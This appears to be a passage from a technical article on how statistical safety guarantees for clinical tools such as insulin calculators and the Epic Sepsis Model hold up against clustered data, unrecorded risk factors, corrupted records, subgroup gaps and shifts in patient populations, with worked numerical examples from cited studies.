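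Shorter blocks also make off-policy evaluation harder, because they divide the same stay into more decisions and the importance weights multiply at each one. The longest record in the study, at 80 hours, contains 20 four-hour decisions or 80 one-hour decisions. Sun and Tang capped a patient's total weight at 1.438 to the power of the number of decisions, which is about 1,400 for 20 decisions and about 4 trillion for 80. A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by counting violations in the original readings, even with four-hour blocks for treatment decisions.

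### Risk factors that nobody records

The insulin formula has no term for exercise, which can lower glucose for hours. A patient with the same glucose, target and meal gets the same dose whether she is about to rest or go for a run. If she exercises after one meal in ten, her glucose might go too low after half of those meals and never after the others. Lows would then follow 5% of her meals overall, so the calculator would meet a 5% limit despite the 50% rate when she exercises.

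A guarantee on the average miss rate can hold even when the alert misses far more patients in a group that the records don't identify. Suppose 10% of a hospital's septic patients take a drug that weakens immunity and suppresses fever, and the sepsis alert has no record of it. If the alert misses 23% of these patients and 3% of the others, it misses 5% overall. The test patients include the same mix, so the average guarantee is valid. But high-risk patients on the drug can look exactly like low-risk patients in the records, so the alert has to give them the same score. The hospital therefore can't lower the threshold only for patients on the drug.

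A more powerful model can't get around this. Dong (2026), in *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning*, explains the underlying result, called the data processing inequality. If Y is the outcome, X the recorded inputs and Z anything computed from those inputs alone, then

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Processing can make the information in X easier to use, but it can't add information about Y that X lacks. More patients with the same inputs would give a more precise estimate of the 5% average without revealing which patients belong to the 23% group.

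How well abstention works also depends on whether the recorded inputs show which cases are uncertain. In one of Dong's examples, answering only the least uncertain half of cases raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.9%. But if two patients have identical inputs, a rule based on those inputs has to abstain on both or neither.

To find a gap like this, someone has to collect the missing feature for at least a sample of patients. The hospital could check the medication lists of septic patients by hand and calculate the miss rate separately for those on the drug. If the gap is large, the developer could add the drug to the alert's inputs and set a separate threshold for patients on it. For a tool that recommends treatment, an unrecorded factor that influenced clinicians' past choices would also be a confounder and could bias the average itself.

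### When staff change what they record

A hospital's records depend on its staff as well as its patients. For example, doctors order a lactate test when they suspect a patient's organs are short of oxygen, so the order is a sign of risk before the result arrives. A learned alert can pick up this pattern.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 40 have sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test for 150 patients, including 38 of the 40, and an alert warns about everyone with an order. It misses 5% of the septic patients. If the laboratory is short of staff and doctors order the test for only 30 of the 40, the alert misses 25%, although the patients are no sicker than before. If the hospital instead starts testing everyone on admission, the alert would pass an evaluation of missed sepsis cases because it misses nobody, but it would warn about all 1,000 patients.

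Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, distinguish the measurements that exist in principle from those that staff record. They use "clinical presence shift" for a change in which tests staff perform and how often, while the patients and the relationship between their condition, their care and the outcome remain the same. After such a shift, the recorded inputs can look different and the same recorded input can correspond to a different level of risk, so a certificate based on earlier data no longer applies.

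Researchers compared weekday and weekend admissions among 31,692 intensive-care patients. They predicted survival from 21 types of laboratory test during the first 24 hours. Weekend patients who went on to do well had fewer kinds of test than similar weekday patients. To measure the effect on predictions, they trained one model on weekday admissions and another on weekend admissions, then evaluated both on the same weekend patients.

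DeepJoint trains a neural network to predict when a patient will next be tested, which tests will be done, and how long the patient will survive. It reportedly transferred from weekdays to weekends better than models that ignored the timing and choice of tests. This goes against the common advice to remove such patterns because they may change. Removing them also discards information about how worried the doctors were, though the lactate example shows why the advice is tempting.

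The experiment is only a partial test of clinical presence shift. Weekend patients have worse outcomes on average, so the two training groups may have differed in how sick they were as well as in how they were tested. The study also included only patients who had each laboratory test at least once in the first day, which excluded many of the least complete records. The mathematical argument for DeepJoint assumes extremely small differences between medical settings, which Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. DeepJoint may make predictions more stable, but it doesn't provide a certificate, so a hospital that changes its testing policy still has to test the alert on patients treated under the new policy.

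### A few corrupted records

The corrections so far assume that most errors are ordinary measurement problems. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas examined how much damage the worst possible errors could do. They imagined an attacker who adds false records to the test data so that a harmful treatment rule passes. Real errors are rarely this harmful, but a test that withstands a given number of an attacker's false records also withstands the same number of accidental ones.

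One experiment used the simulated diabetes patient from the 2017 study. On a scale where higher is better, the old settings had a value of about 0.218 and the new ones about 0.145, so the safety test should have rejected the new settings. The researchers started with 1,500 genuine records and added false ones that combined a perfect outcome with the largest possible importance weight. With ordinary importance weighting, 49 false records were enough to make the test approve the new settings almost every time, while one was enough with the weighted version, which divides by the sum of the weights.

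Hoeffding's inequality explains why 49 false records are enough. With 1,549 records (1,500 genuine and 49 false) and δ at 5%, the safety margin is about 0.031 × b, where b is the largest possible weight. Each false record adds b to the sum of the weighted outcomes, so the 49 raise the average by about 0.032 × b. This cancels the margin however large b is, so only about 3% of the data needs to be false. Ozisik and Thomas compare this amount of false data to a morning of data from a wrongly configured insulin pump.

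Ozisik and Thomas warn that these two numbers don't show ordinary weighting to be more robust. The margin for ordinary weighting grows with b, so when b is large, the bound from genuine records is far below zero and the test rejects good rules as well as bad ones. The weighted version estimates a rule's value more accurately and has a margin of only about 0.032, so a small change in the estimate can change whether the rule passes. If the genuine weights add up to 1,500 and a false record has a weight of 150,000, that record has 99% of the total, and its perfect outcome raises the estimate from about 0.145 to nearly 1. Extreme weights can also occur without an attacker. The largest in Rhee's stroke registry was close to 10^15, and a wrong drug name in one such record could determine the whole result.

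Ozisik and Thomas propose Panacea, a method that caps the importance weights. The user states the largest number of records that could be corrupt and the largest increase in the bound, α, that those records may cause. Panacea calculates the cap from these two numbers. In the diabetes simulation, with the weighted version and α at 0.01, getting the harmful settings approved took 65 false records instead of one. With α at 1, one false record was again enough because the cap was too high to have any effect.

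The protection depends on the user's estimate of how many records are corrupt, and in these experiments Panacea was given the true number. The new settings were only 0.073 worse than the old ones, so a guarantee that allows the bound to rise by α = 0.1 does not by itself rule out approving them. To prevent that, the developer also has to require the bound to exceed the old treatment's value by at least α. A lower cap also reduces the weight of genuine records, so the test will more often keep the old treatment when the new one is better.

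Tests that count violations without weights are easier to protect against wrong records, because each one changes the count by only one. In the earlier example, a hospital tested its sepsis alert on 300 septic patients and could accept eight misses at a 5% limit. If up to three of those records might wrongly show that the alert caught the sepsis, the hospital should accept only five recorded misses. It could set that figure of three by having clinicians check a random sample of charts and allowing for sampling error.

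## Local data and the gap between the average and the next patient

The overall violation rate can be 5% even when the rate is 30% in a tenth of patients and about 2.2% in the rest.

The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that the US company Epic supplies with its hospital record software, has such a gap. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the second version while it ran at three hospitals near Boston without showing staff its scores. With the alert threshold at 25 out of 100, it caught 62% of 1,049 sepsis cases, including 67% of those in patients over 69 but 35% of those in patients under 34. The youngest group had 54 cases, so its true figure could plausibly be from 24% to 49%, but even the top of that range is well below the average.

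The shared threshold probably explains much of the gap. A risk score's AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, so the model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it in the younger group. But less than 1% of the young patients without sepsis reached the threshold, compared with 32% of the older ones. A lower threshold for young patients would probably catch more sepsis while adding few false alarms.

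### Why no method can cover every patient profile

Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it averages over all patients, and conditional if it holds for patients with particular characteristics. Ideally, a guarantee would be conditional on everything in the next patient's record. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why that is out of reach. Weight, age and laboratory values vary continuously, so the test data almost never include a patient with exactly the same profile. Unless the developer assumes that similar patients have similar risks, the next patient could be an exception to everything the data show. Without that assumption, a method that guaranteed 95% set coverage for every profile would have to give intervals of infinite average length for almost all profiles.

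Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker goal, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, including groups nobody has thought of. Requiring 99.5% coverage overall achieves this. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of patients, so even if they all fall in one tenth of the population, the error rate there is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do meaningfully better. For a violation limit, the same approach takes at least 598 clean cases instead of 59, and it still doesn't protect groups smaller than a tenth of patients.

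### Certificates for named groups

A developer can do better by naming the groups in advance and testing each one separately. Suppose a hospital wants to limit missed sepsis to 5% in each of five groups, with 95% confidence that all five certificates are correct. It sets δ at 1% for each group, so each group needs at least 90 septic patients without a miss. If only about 5% of septic patients are under 34, as at the Boston hospitals, the hospital needs about 1,750 septic patients to find 90 in that group.

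Conformal methods have a similar cost. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) warns that separate calibration becomes unstable in groups with few calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) handles overlapping groups, and a version that uses some randomness achieves exact coverage for any finite list of them, but only on average over calibration datasets. For a high-probability guarantee, *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives an upper limit on how far a group's coverage can fall short:

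shortfall ≤ (4 / group's share of patients) × ( √( (d/n) × ln(n/d) ) + t )

Here n is the number of calibration cases, d is the number of groups, and the limit fails with probability at most e^(−nt²). Halving a group's share doubles the possible shortfall. With 10,000 cases and ten equal groups, the limit is above 100%, so this version is too loose to use directly. The paper later tightens it.

Protecting a group can also make the tool's answers less precise. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) compared two corrections for groups of Alzheimer's patients whose prediction intervals were too narrow. Both achieved almost the same coverage, but one widened the intervals for rare clinical groups to 1.68 times their uncorrected width, while the other's were up to 35% narrower. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*,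 write that protecting the hardest group can enlarge the prediction sets for everyone, and that hospitals may need sensitive information to assign patients to groups. Their method instead learns which patients can share calibration data. It narrowed the coverage gaps in experiments, but the standard guarantee they prove for it still holds only on average over all patients.

Certifying an error limit for each of two groups doesn't guarantee that limit for patients who belong to both. If half of the septic patients under 34 are women, an alert could miss 10% of those women and none of the young men, and still meet a 5% limit for patients under 34. It could also meet the limit for women, because young women are a small share of all septic women. A developer who wants to protect young women has to name them as a group before seeing the results. Otherwise the choice of groups depends on the test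 data, which invalidates the bound.

### Counting patients instead of days

A test set can look large because it contains the same people many times. Suppose 100 people use an insulin calculator for 50 days each, and the safety test scores each of the 5,000 days as a violation or not. Some people go low far more often than others, so two days from one person tend to be more alike than two days from different people. The within-patient correlation, ρ, measures this on a scale where 0 means no extra similarity and 1 means that all of a person's days have the same result. The loss of information is

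design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

where m is the number of days per person and n is the total. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the 5,000 days carry the information of about 463 independent ones. Following the same people for a whole year would raise this only to 495, and no length of follow-up could raise it above 500. Recruiting another 100 people for 50 days would double it to 926.

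The correction can change whether the calculator passes. If 4.2% of days have a violation, a bell-curve approximation gives an upper bound of 4.7% for 5,000 independent days and 5.7% for 463, so the calculator meets a 5% limit only with the larger count.

Ordinary differences between patients can produce a correlation of 0.2. If a tenth of patients go low on 30% of days and the rest on 2.2%, ρ is already about 0.15. This uneven risk makes the average misleading for individual patients and also harder to estimate.

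A developer who doesn't know ρ can pick one day at random from each person. That leaves 100 independent cases, and the exact test allows one violation among them. The developer can instead count a person as a violation if they go low on more than 5 of the 50 days. Then 59 people with no violations among them are enough to show that at most 5% of people have that many lows, which also prevents a few patients from bearing most of the harm. If only the same 100 people keep using the calculator, the differences between them matter less, because the certificate doesn't have to cover anyone new.

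### Thirty slides and 3,605 cells

He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *PathoSafe*, showed what happens when a safety test ignores such clusters. Their malaria detector, which classifies single blood cells in microscope images, misclassified 23.9% of cells on average when the images were blurred and noisy. A small program can restore the images first, and the researchers wanted to certify that it brought the error rate below 23.9%.

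The 3,605 calibration cells came from only 30 slides. A test that treated the cells as independent gave an upper bound of 5.4%, and the restoration program passed easily. The program failed when the test used each slide's average error as one observation, which raised the bound to 25.2%, or 26.6% when averaged over three runs.

The researchers then split the slides into new calibration and test groups 200 times, keeping all cells from a slide in the same group. The cell-based bound held in only 40 of the 200 splits, although its stated confidence was 95%. The slide-based bound held in all 200.

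Restoration probably does help, because the average error per slide was only 5.9%, but 30 slides are too few to prove it. He and colleagues calculate that 38 independent slides would be enough with the tightest valid formula they tried, and 68 with Hoeffding's inequality. The slides held between 65 and 315 cells, and giving more weight to those with more cells made the shortage worse by reducing the effective number of slides from 30 to 21.5. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the slides, gave an apparently passing bound of 9.8%, but that bound is not guaranteed to hold with so few slides.

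All 200 re-splits reused the same pool of about 30 slides, so the 20% and 100% success rates may not carry over to another clinic. The 23.9% figure also varied widely between runs, and He and colleagues describe 38 slides as a rough minimum. But the verdict reverses regardless of the exact figures. A hospital that receives a certificate based on thousands of images, meals or hours should ask how many patients the data came from.

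### The Epic Sepsis Model in different hospitals

Patients in one hospital also resemble each other and receive similar care, so each hospital is a cluster. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the AUC was 0.63, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its positive results were correct. This performance was worse than earlier reports had suggested.

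*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic disputed the study. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (University of Michigan IHPI), one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributed the difference to the definition of sepsis, which Epic had based on billing codes. A developer's safety guarantee can therefore be correct and still not apply to a hospital that defines the harm differently.

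Results for the first version also differed between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and lets hospitals tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in four health systems after local tuning. It outperformed the first version in all four, but results still varied across them. The monthly figures in the table are calculated from the study's case counts and dates.

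| Health system | Sepsis cases per month | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | about 340 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | about 130 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (six hospitals) | about 940 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | about 150 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The study included 227,091 encounters from four health systems, and the number of systems is more relevant than the number of encounters for predicting how the model will do in a fifth.

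Even the 60% overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. It leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model has no reliable score for them. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught to about 42%. All these miss rates are far above 5%, so a hospital that wanted a 5% limit would need a much lower threshold.

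### What a hospital gains from its own data

A hospital can first use local data to check an imported certificate. Problems can show up quickly. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of four or more misses among the first 20 septic patients would be only 1.6%, so a hospital that sees four has good reason to stop relying on the certificate. Confirming that the certificate holds takes longer, because even with no misses in 20 patients, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 14%.

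The hospital can also recalibrate the alert by choosing its own threshold. The search used for risk-controlling prediction sets gives both the threshold and a new bound from one batch of septic patients. Retuning the model, by contrast, requires separate test data.

Before collecting any cases, the hospital can measure how much its records differ from the developer's. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) offers free software that scores the difference between two hospitals' data from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Comparing inputs is fast because it doesn't require outcomes, but even when the inputs are similar overall, patients with the same inputs may have different risks at the two hospitals.

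An alert's measured performance also depends on whether the hospital counts hospitalizations or hourly scores. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the same alert both ways. Using the highest score from each hospitalization, or from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, they found an AUC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for every true one. Using hourly scores, as staff would encounter them, they found an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that certifies a miss rate per patient should therefore report the number of alerts separately.

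### How long a small hospital has to wait

Suppose a small hospital has 5,000 emergency and inpatient encounters a year and 3.3% of them involve sepsis, the average in the four health systems, which gives 165 sepsis cases a year. Collecting the minimum of 59 cases would take a little over four months, but a good alert usually fails a test that small. Collecting 300 would take 22 months, and an alert with a true miss rate of 3% would still pass a 5% limit slightly less than half the time. Collecting 1,000 would take six years. If patients under 34 again make up about 5% of cases, collecting even 59 cases in that group would take seven years.

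Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system using the model validate it locally, and note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing so. The validation may also be worth repeating, because a local certificate covers only the version of the tool and the period that the hospital tested. But each repeat adds another chance of error. Five yearly tests, each with δ at 5%, have up to a 25% chance of wrongly approving the alert at least once. Setting δ at 1% each year caps the total at 5% but raises the minimum to 90 cases a year.

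Labeling local data is also slow, because automated sepsis labels don't always agree with a doctor's review of the chart, and reviewing 300 charts at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours. The labels in Wong and colleagues' study also required cultures and antibiotics, so a septic patient whom both the alert and the doctors missed would not count as a miss. Reviewers would have to sample charts without a sepsis label to find such patients.

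Delay is a smaller problem for sepsis, which a hospital can usually label within days, than for an outcome such as disability three months after a stroke. But a small hospital needs almost two years to collect 300 cases, and by then the oldest may no longer represent its current patients.

These objections weigh against demanding a full certificate from every small hospital every year, but they are much weaker against a regular check of the latest 20 or 30 septic patients, which can catch a serious failure. A small hospital could also accept a 10% limit, which takes at least 29 clean cases, or pool its data with similar hospitals. Pooling gives an average across those hospitals, so again it doesn't show how the alert performs in each one.

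### When one patient's data are enough

The most local data are measurements on the patient herself. They can't be used to certify a sepsis alert for her, because most people have sepsis once or never, but they could be used to certify an insulin calculator, because she produces a new result every day. Testing only one person, as the two insulin simulations did, is not a drawback if the certificate covers only that person.

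If she uses fixed settings for 59 days without a low, the exact upper bound on her rate is 5% of days, if the days are independent. But an infection or a holiday can affect a whole week. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.3 and fades steadily over longer gaps, 59 days provide about as much information as 32 independent days, and she would need about 110 days for the same bound. Counting meals instead of days would increase the number of cases, but meals on the same day are probably even more closely correlated.

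Before she has enough days for a certificate, data from other patients can improve the estimate of her risk, at the price of an assumption about how risk varies between people. Suppose individual rates follow a Beta distribution with an average of 5% and a within-patient correlation of 0.2. After n days with k lows, the estimate of her own rate is

(k + 0.2) / (n + 4)

The population average then has only as much influence as four of her own days. If she has three lows in her first 20 days, the estimate is 13%, so a certificate showing an average of 5% should not reassure her.

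A personal certificate needs a harm that is common enough to measure, appears quickly and is reliably recorded by her sensor. Lows below 70 mg/dL can qualify, but severe lows are too rare. Her records must also come from a period when she used the settings under test, or when her settings were deliberately varied at random and included them. Her response to insulin must also stay the same during the test and afterwards. Over 110 days, a change in weight or a new exercise routine could alter it.

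## When the patient population or its outcomes change

A certificate applies to the patient population that supplied the test data. If a hospital later treats different patients, or treats similar patients differently, the violation rate can rise even if the tool stays the same. The possible repairs depend on the change. Fernández-Narro and colleagues distinguish three kinds, each of which leaves something different unchanged.

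| Change | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes | The risk of a patient with given inputs | The hospital admits more older patients |
| Prevalence shift: the disease becomes more or less common | The range of inputs among patients with the disease, and among those without it | Infections rise in winter |
| Concept shift: the same inputs lead to different outcomes | The mix of inputs | A new treatment changes how the disease progresses |

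Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues note in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) that most real changes combine several kinds, whereas each standard repair assumes only one. A change in what staff record can also resemble any of the three kinds.

### A different mix of patients

Suppose an insulin calculator causes a low after 2% of low-risk patients' meals and 20% of high-risk patients' meals. If high-risk patients account for 10% of meals, the overall rate is

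0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

If their share grows to 30%, it becomes

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%

The calculator and each patient's risk are the same, but the overall rate has risen from below a 5% limit to well above it. The rate exceeds the limit when more than one in six patients are high-risk.

Each extra point of high-risk share adds 0.18 points to the overall rate, because the two groups' rates are 18 points apart. If the two rates were equal, the mix would not affect the overall rate. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proves the same linear relation for the share of people who receive a positive prediction, and gives a method for training classifiers to keep that share near a chosen level whatever the mix. A classifier trained this way on income data from California was tested on 11 other US states with different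 racial mixes. Its rate stayed closer to the target than the alternatives' rates did but still varied, probably because the states differ in more than their racial mix.

A hospital that knows the new mix and has a separate violation rate for each group can recalculate the total without waiting for new outcomes. If it has only a single test set, it can reweight the cases instead. Each high-risk case gets a weight of 30/10 = 3, and each low-risk case gets 70/90 ≈ 0.78. These are importance weights again, applied to types of patient instead of treatments, and as before they reduce the effective sample size. After reweighting, a test set of 1,000 cases with the original mix provides only as much information as 692 equally weighted cases.

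Reweighting works only if the records identify the risk group. In an earlier example, a sepsis alert missed 23% of septic patients who took an unrecorded drug and 3% of the others. If the share taking the drug doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 7%, but the recorded inputs may look the same. This change in mix appears in the records as a concept shift, which the hospital cannot correct by reweighting.

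### Planning for a new mix with Shifty

A developer can also allow for a change in the patient mix before it happens. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced Shifty, a family of algorithms that does this as part of the safety test. The user names one characteristic whose proportions may change, such as age group, and gives either the new proportions or a range for each. Shifty needs no data from the new population, but it assumes that the patients within each group stay the same in every other respect.

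Shifty reweights the test cases to the new proportions before computing the bound. If the user gave ranges for the proportions, Shifty searches within them for the mix that produces the highest upper bound, and the tool passes only if that bound is within the limit.

The width of the ranges can determine whether a tool passes. If the high-risk share in the insulin example could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the worst true rate is 4.7%, and the calculator can pass a 5% limit with enough data. If the share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the worst true rate is 7.4%, and the calculator can't pass even with more data. A developer may want to narrow the range so that it passes, but the guarantee doesn't apply if the real mix falls outside that range.

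The weights also have to be calculated for the patients the constraint covers. If patients over 69 make up 40% of admissions, and 6% of them develop sepsis compared with 2% of younger patients, the older group makes up two thirds of septic patients. If their share of admissions rises to 60%, their share of septic patients rises to 82%. A test for missed sepsis should therefore weight them by 0.82/0.67 = 1.23, not by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Shifty's formula makes this adjustment using the sepsis rate in each age group.

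Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census data and Brazilian university records, not on patients. In one census experiment, the algorithms had to predict who earned more than $50,000 while limiting differences between Black and white people. The share of one sex then fell from 32% to 15%. According to *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, Shifty returned unfair models in fewer than 5% of trials after the shift, as guaranteed. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the limit before the shift but often violated it afterwards.

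Each setting had only 25 trials, and even 25 trials without a failure would only put an upper bound of 11% on the failure rate. The main support for Shifty is therefore its mathematical proof. But the version used in the experiments relies on Student's t, so its bound is approximate.

Shifty usually found a solution once it had enough data, and it needed only slightly more than ordinary Seldonian algorithms. When the user gave exact proportions, the main exceptions were three of the five fairness constraints on the university records, for which Shifty tended to return no solution. Giguere and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of those constraints, which every other algorithm violated too often. Large weights may also have contributed. One racial group grew from 0.6% to 30% of students in this experiment, so its records had a weight of about 50, and 10,000 test records were worth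 only about 650 unweighted ones. When the user gave ranges instead of exact proportions, Shifty also frequently returned no solution for some constraints.

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments with the original code, making small adjustments. Their results supported the guarantee, but they could not confirm the claim that Shifty loses no accuracy.

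The hardest assumption for a hospital to defend is that patients within each group stay the same. A hospital that opens a cancer centre may admit more patients over 69, and they will also be sicker than the patients that age it admitted before. Reweighting by age would correct for their number but not for how sick they are.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction allows all the recorded inputs to change at once, as long as patients with the same inputs keep the same risk. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Each patient's weight is

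w(x) = (frequency of inputs x in the new population) / (frequency of inputs x in the old population)

The method sorts the calibration scores as before, then adds up the patients' weights instead of counting patients, stopping when the sum reaches 1 − α of the total. The total, which includes the new patient's weight, replaces the "n + 1" of the ordinary method.

For example, suppose 17 of 19 calibration patients are low-risk, each with a weight of 0.78, and 2 are high-risk, each with a weight of 3. Their weights add up to 19.2. If the next patient is low-risk, the total is 20, and the method can find a threshold for a 90% target. If the next patient is high-risk, the total is 22.2. The calibration patients then have only 86.5% of the weight, so none of their scores is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the tool has to output every label. The old data contain too few patients like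 this one to support a more specific answer.

To calculate the weights, the hospital needs recorded inputs from the new population but no outcomes. It can train a classifier to tell new records from old ones. If the training data has equal numbers of both, a record to which the classifier assigns a 75% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The guarantee is exact only if the weights are, and it holds on average over calibration batches rather than with probability 1 − δ. It also requires the old data to include every type of patient in the new population. For example, if a hospital that has treated only adults opens a children's ward, reweighting its old records can't extend the guarantee to children.

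### When sepsis becomes more or less common

The effect of a prevalence shift depends on which error the certificate limits. The table shows results for 1,000 patients screened by an alert that catches 95% of those with sepsis and raises a false alarm for 20% of the others.

| Patients with sepsis | Missed septic patients | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 196 | 9% |
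| 4% | 2 | 192 | 17% |
| 8% | 4 | 184 | 29% |

The alert misses 5% of septic patients in every row. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that this rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same when a disease becomes more or less common, provided that the distribution of inputs doesn't change among patients with the disease or among those without it. A certificate for the rate of missed sepsis therefore remains valid even though the number of missed patients doubles from the second row to the third. However, a change in the sepsis rate can invalidate a certificate for the share of alerts that are correct. If a hospital halved its sepsis rate by preventing infections, staff would get about ten false alarms for every correct alert instead of five and might start to ignore the alerts.

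If both error rates have stayed the same, the hospital can estimate the new prevalence without any diagnoses:

share of patients flagged = prevalence × 95% + (1 − prevalence) × 20%

If the alert flags 26% of patients, the estimated prevalence is 8%. But this estimate is noisy. At a hospital with 5,000 encounters a year, one month of data (about 417 encounters) would give a 95% interval from about 2% to 14%.

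The estimate can also be wrong because the false-alarm rate has changed, which more data won't fix. If a new virus causes fevers that look like sepsis, that rate might rise to 24% while prevalence stays at 4%. The alert would then flag 26.8% of patients, and the formula would give a prevalence of 9.1%.

Asiaee and Aryan consider their assumption most plausible when people's baseline risk or exposure changes. It is less plausible if sepsis seems more common because doctors have started to diagnose milder cases. Septic patients would then typically look healthier in the records, and the alert would probably miss a larger share of them.

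### When the same inputs lead to different outcomes

In a concept shift, patients look the same but their risk has changed. For example, a hospital might start giving a drug that suppresses fever, which makes a normal temperature less reassuring. If the distribution of recorded inputs hasn't changed, weighted conformal prediction gives every patient a weight of 1 and leaves the threshold as it was, so the problem can only be detected from new outcomes.

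The hospital also has to keep old cases out of the new test. If 300 old septic patients had a miss rate of 3% and 30 new ones have a rate of 15%, the combined rate is 4.1%, which looks acceptable under a 5% limit. But with only the 30 new patients, even zero misses would give an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate. The hospital may have to turn the alert off, or use a much more cautious threshold, until it has enough new cases.

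*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared prevalence and concept shifts in a controlled experiment. The experiment used CLINC, a set of short requests to a software assistant, so the results aren't clinical. (The study included one medical dataset, of skin-lesion images, but didn't test it under a controlled shift.) A program sorts the requests into categories and abstains when unsure, and the certificate requires at least 90% of its answers to be correct.

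For the prevalence shift, the researchers raised the share of requests that fit none of the categories to 30%. With the old thresholds, only 75.3% of answers were correct. Reweighting with the exact proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the program answered only 45.5% of requests. When the researchers had to estimate the proportions, as a hospital would, the program answered 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of its answers were correct, below the target. The percentages of correct answers exclude any repetition in which the program answered nothing.

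To simulate concept shift, they turned a share of the program's confident correct answers into errors and left the requests unchanged. Reweighting couldn't correct for this because it relies on changes in the requests. When 5% of those answers became errors, recalibrating on newly labelled requests restored the share of correct answers to 91.3%, with an answer rate of 0.517. At 10%, the program couldn't certify any threshold in any repetition, presumably because even its most confident answers were wrong about as often as the limit allowed.

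A tool can also become impossible to certify in practice while its error rate is still within the limit. Priye and colleagues calculated how many answered cases each of 50 groups needs for an 80% chance of passing a 10% error limit. Each group needs 450 cases if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. A hospital whose alert has drifted close to the limit may therefore have to withdraw it for lack of evidence, even if its error rate is still below the limit.

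### A limit that covers every kind of change

A developer who can't predict what will change can use a bound that covers all three kinds. The total variation distance, d, is the largest difference between two populations in the probability of any event:

d = largest value of | new probability of A − old probability of A |, over all events A

A violation is one such event, so

new violation rate ≤ old violation rate + d

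The populations here include outcomes as well as inputs, so the bound also covers concept shift. For a limit on missed sepsis, the populations include only septic patients.

This generality makes the bound very pessimistic. In the insulin example, d is 20 points because the high-risk share rose from 10% to 30% and nothing else changed. The bound is therefore 23.8%, while the true rate is 7.4%. The rate would reach 23.8% only if people who always go low replaced people who never do.

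*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab et al., 2022) proves a more flexible version for differences between groups. If the harm rises by at most a constant L times the size of the shift, then the new harm is at most the old harm plus L times the largest shift allowed. The same reasoning applies to violation rates. In the insulin example, L is 0.18 if only the mix can change, and 3.8% + 0.18 × 20% gives exactly 7.4%. This bound is much tighter because it assumes that no other kind of change occurs.

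A hospital can use the total variation bound to set an expiry date for the guarantee. Suppose a test shows that the violation rate is at most 3%, the limit is 5%, and the hospital assumes that d grows by no more than 0.5 percentage points a month. The 2-point margin then lasts four months. Showing a 3% bound takes at least 99 test cases without a violation, compared with 59 for a 5% bound. Even with a certified rate of zero, the guarantee would expire after ten months.

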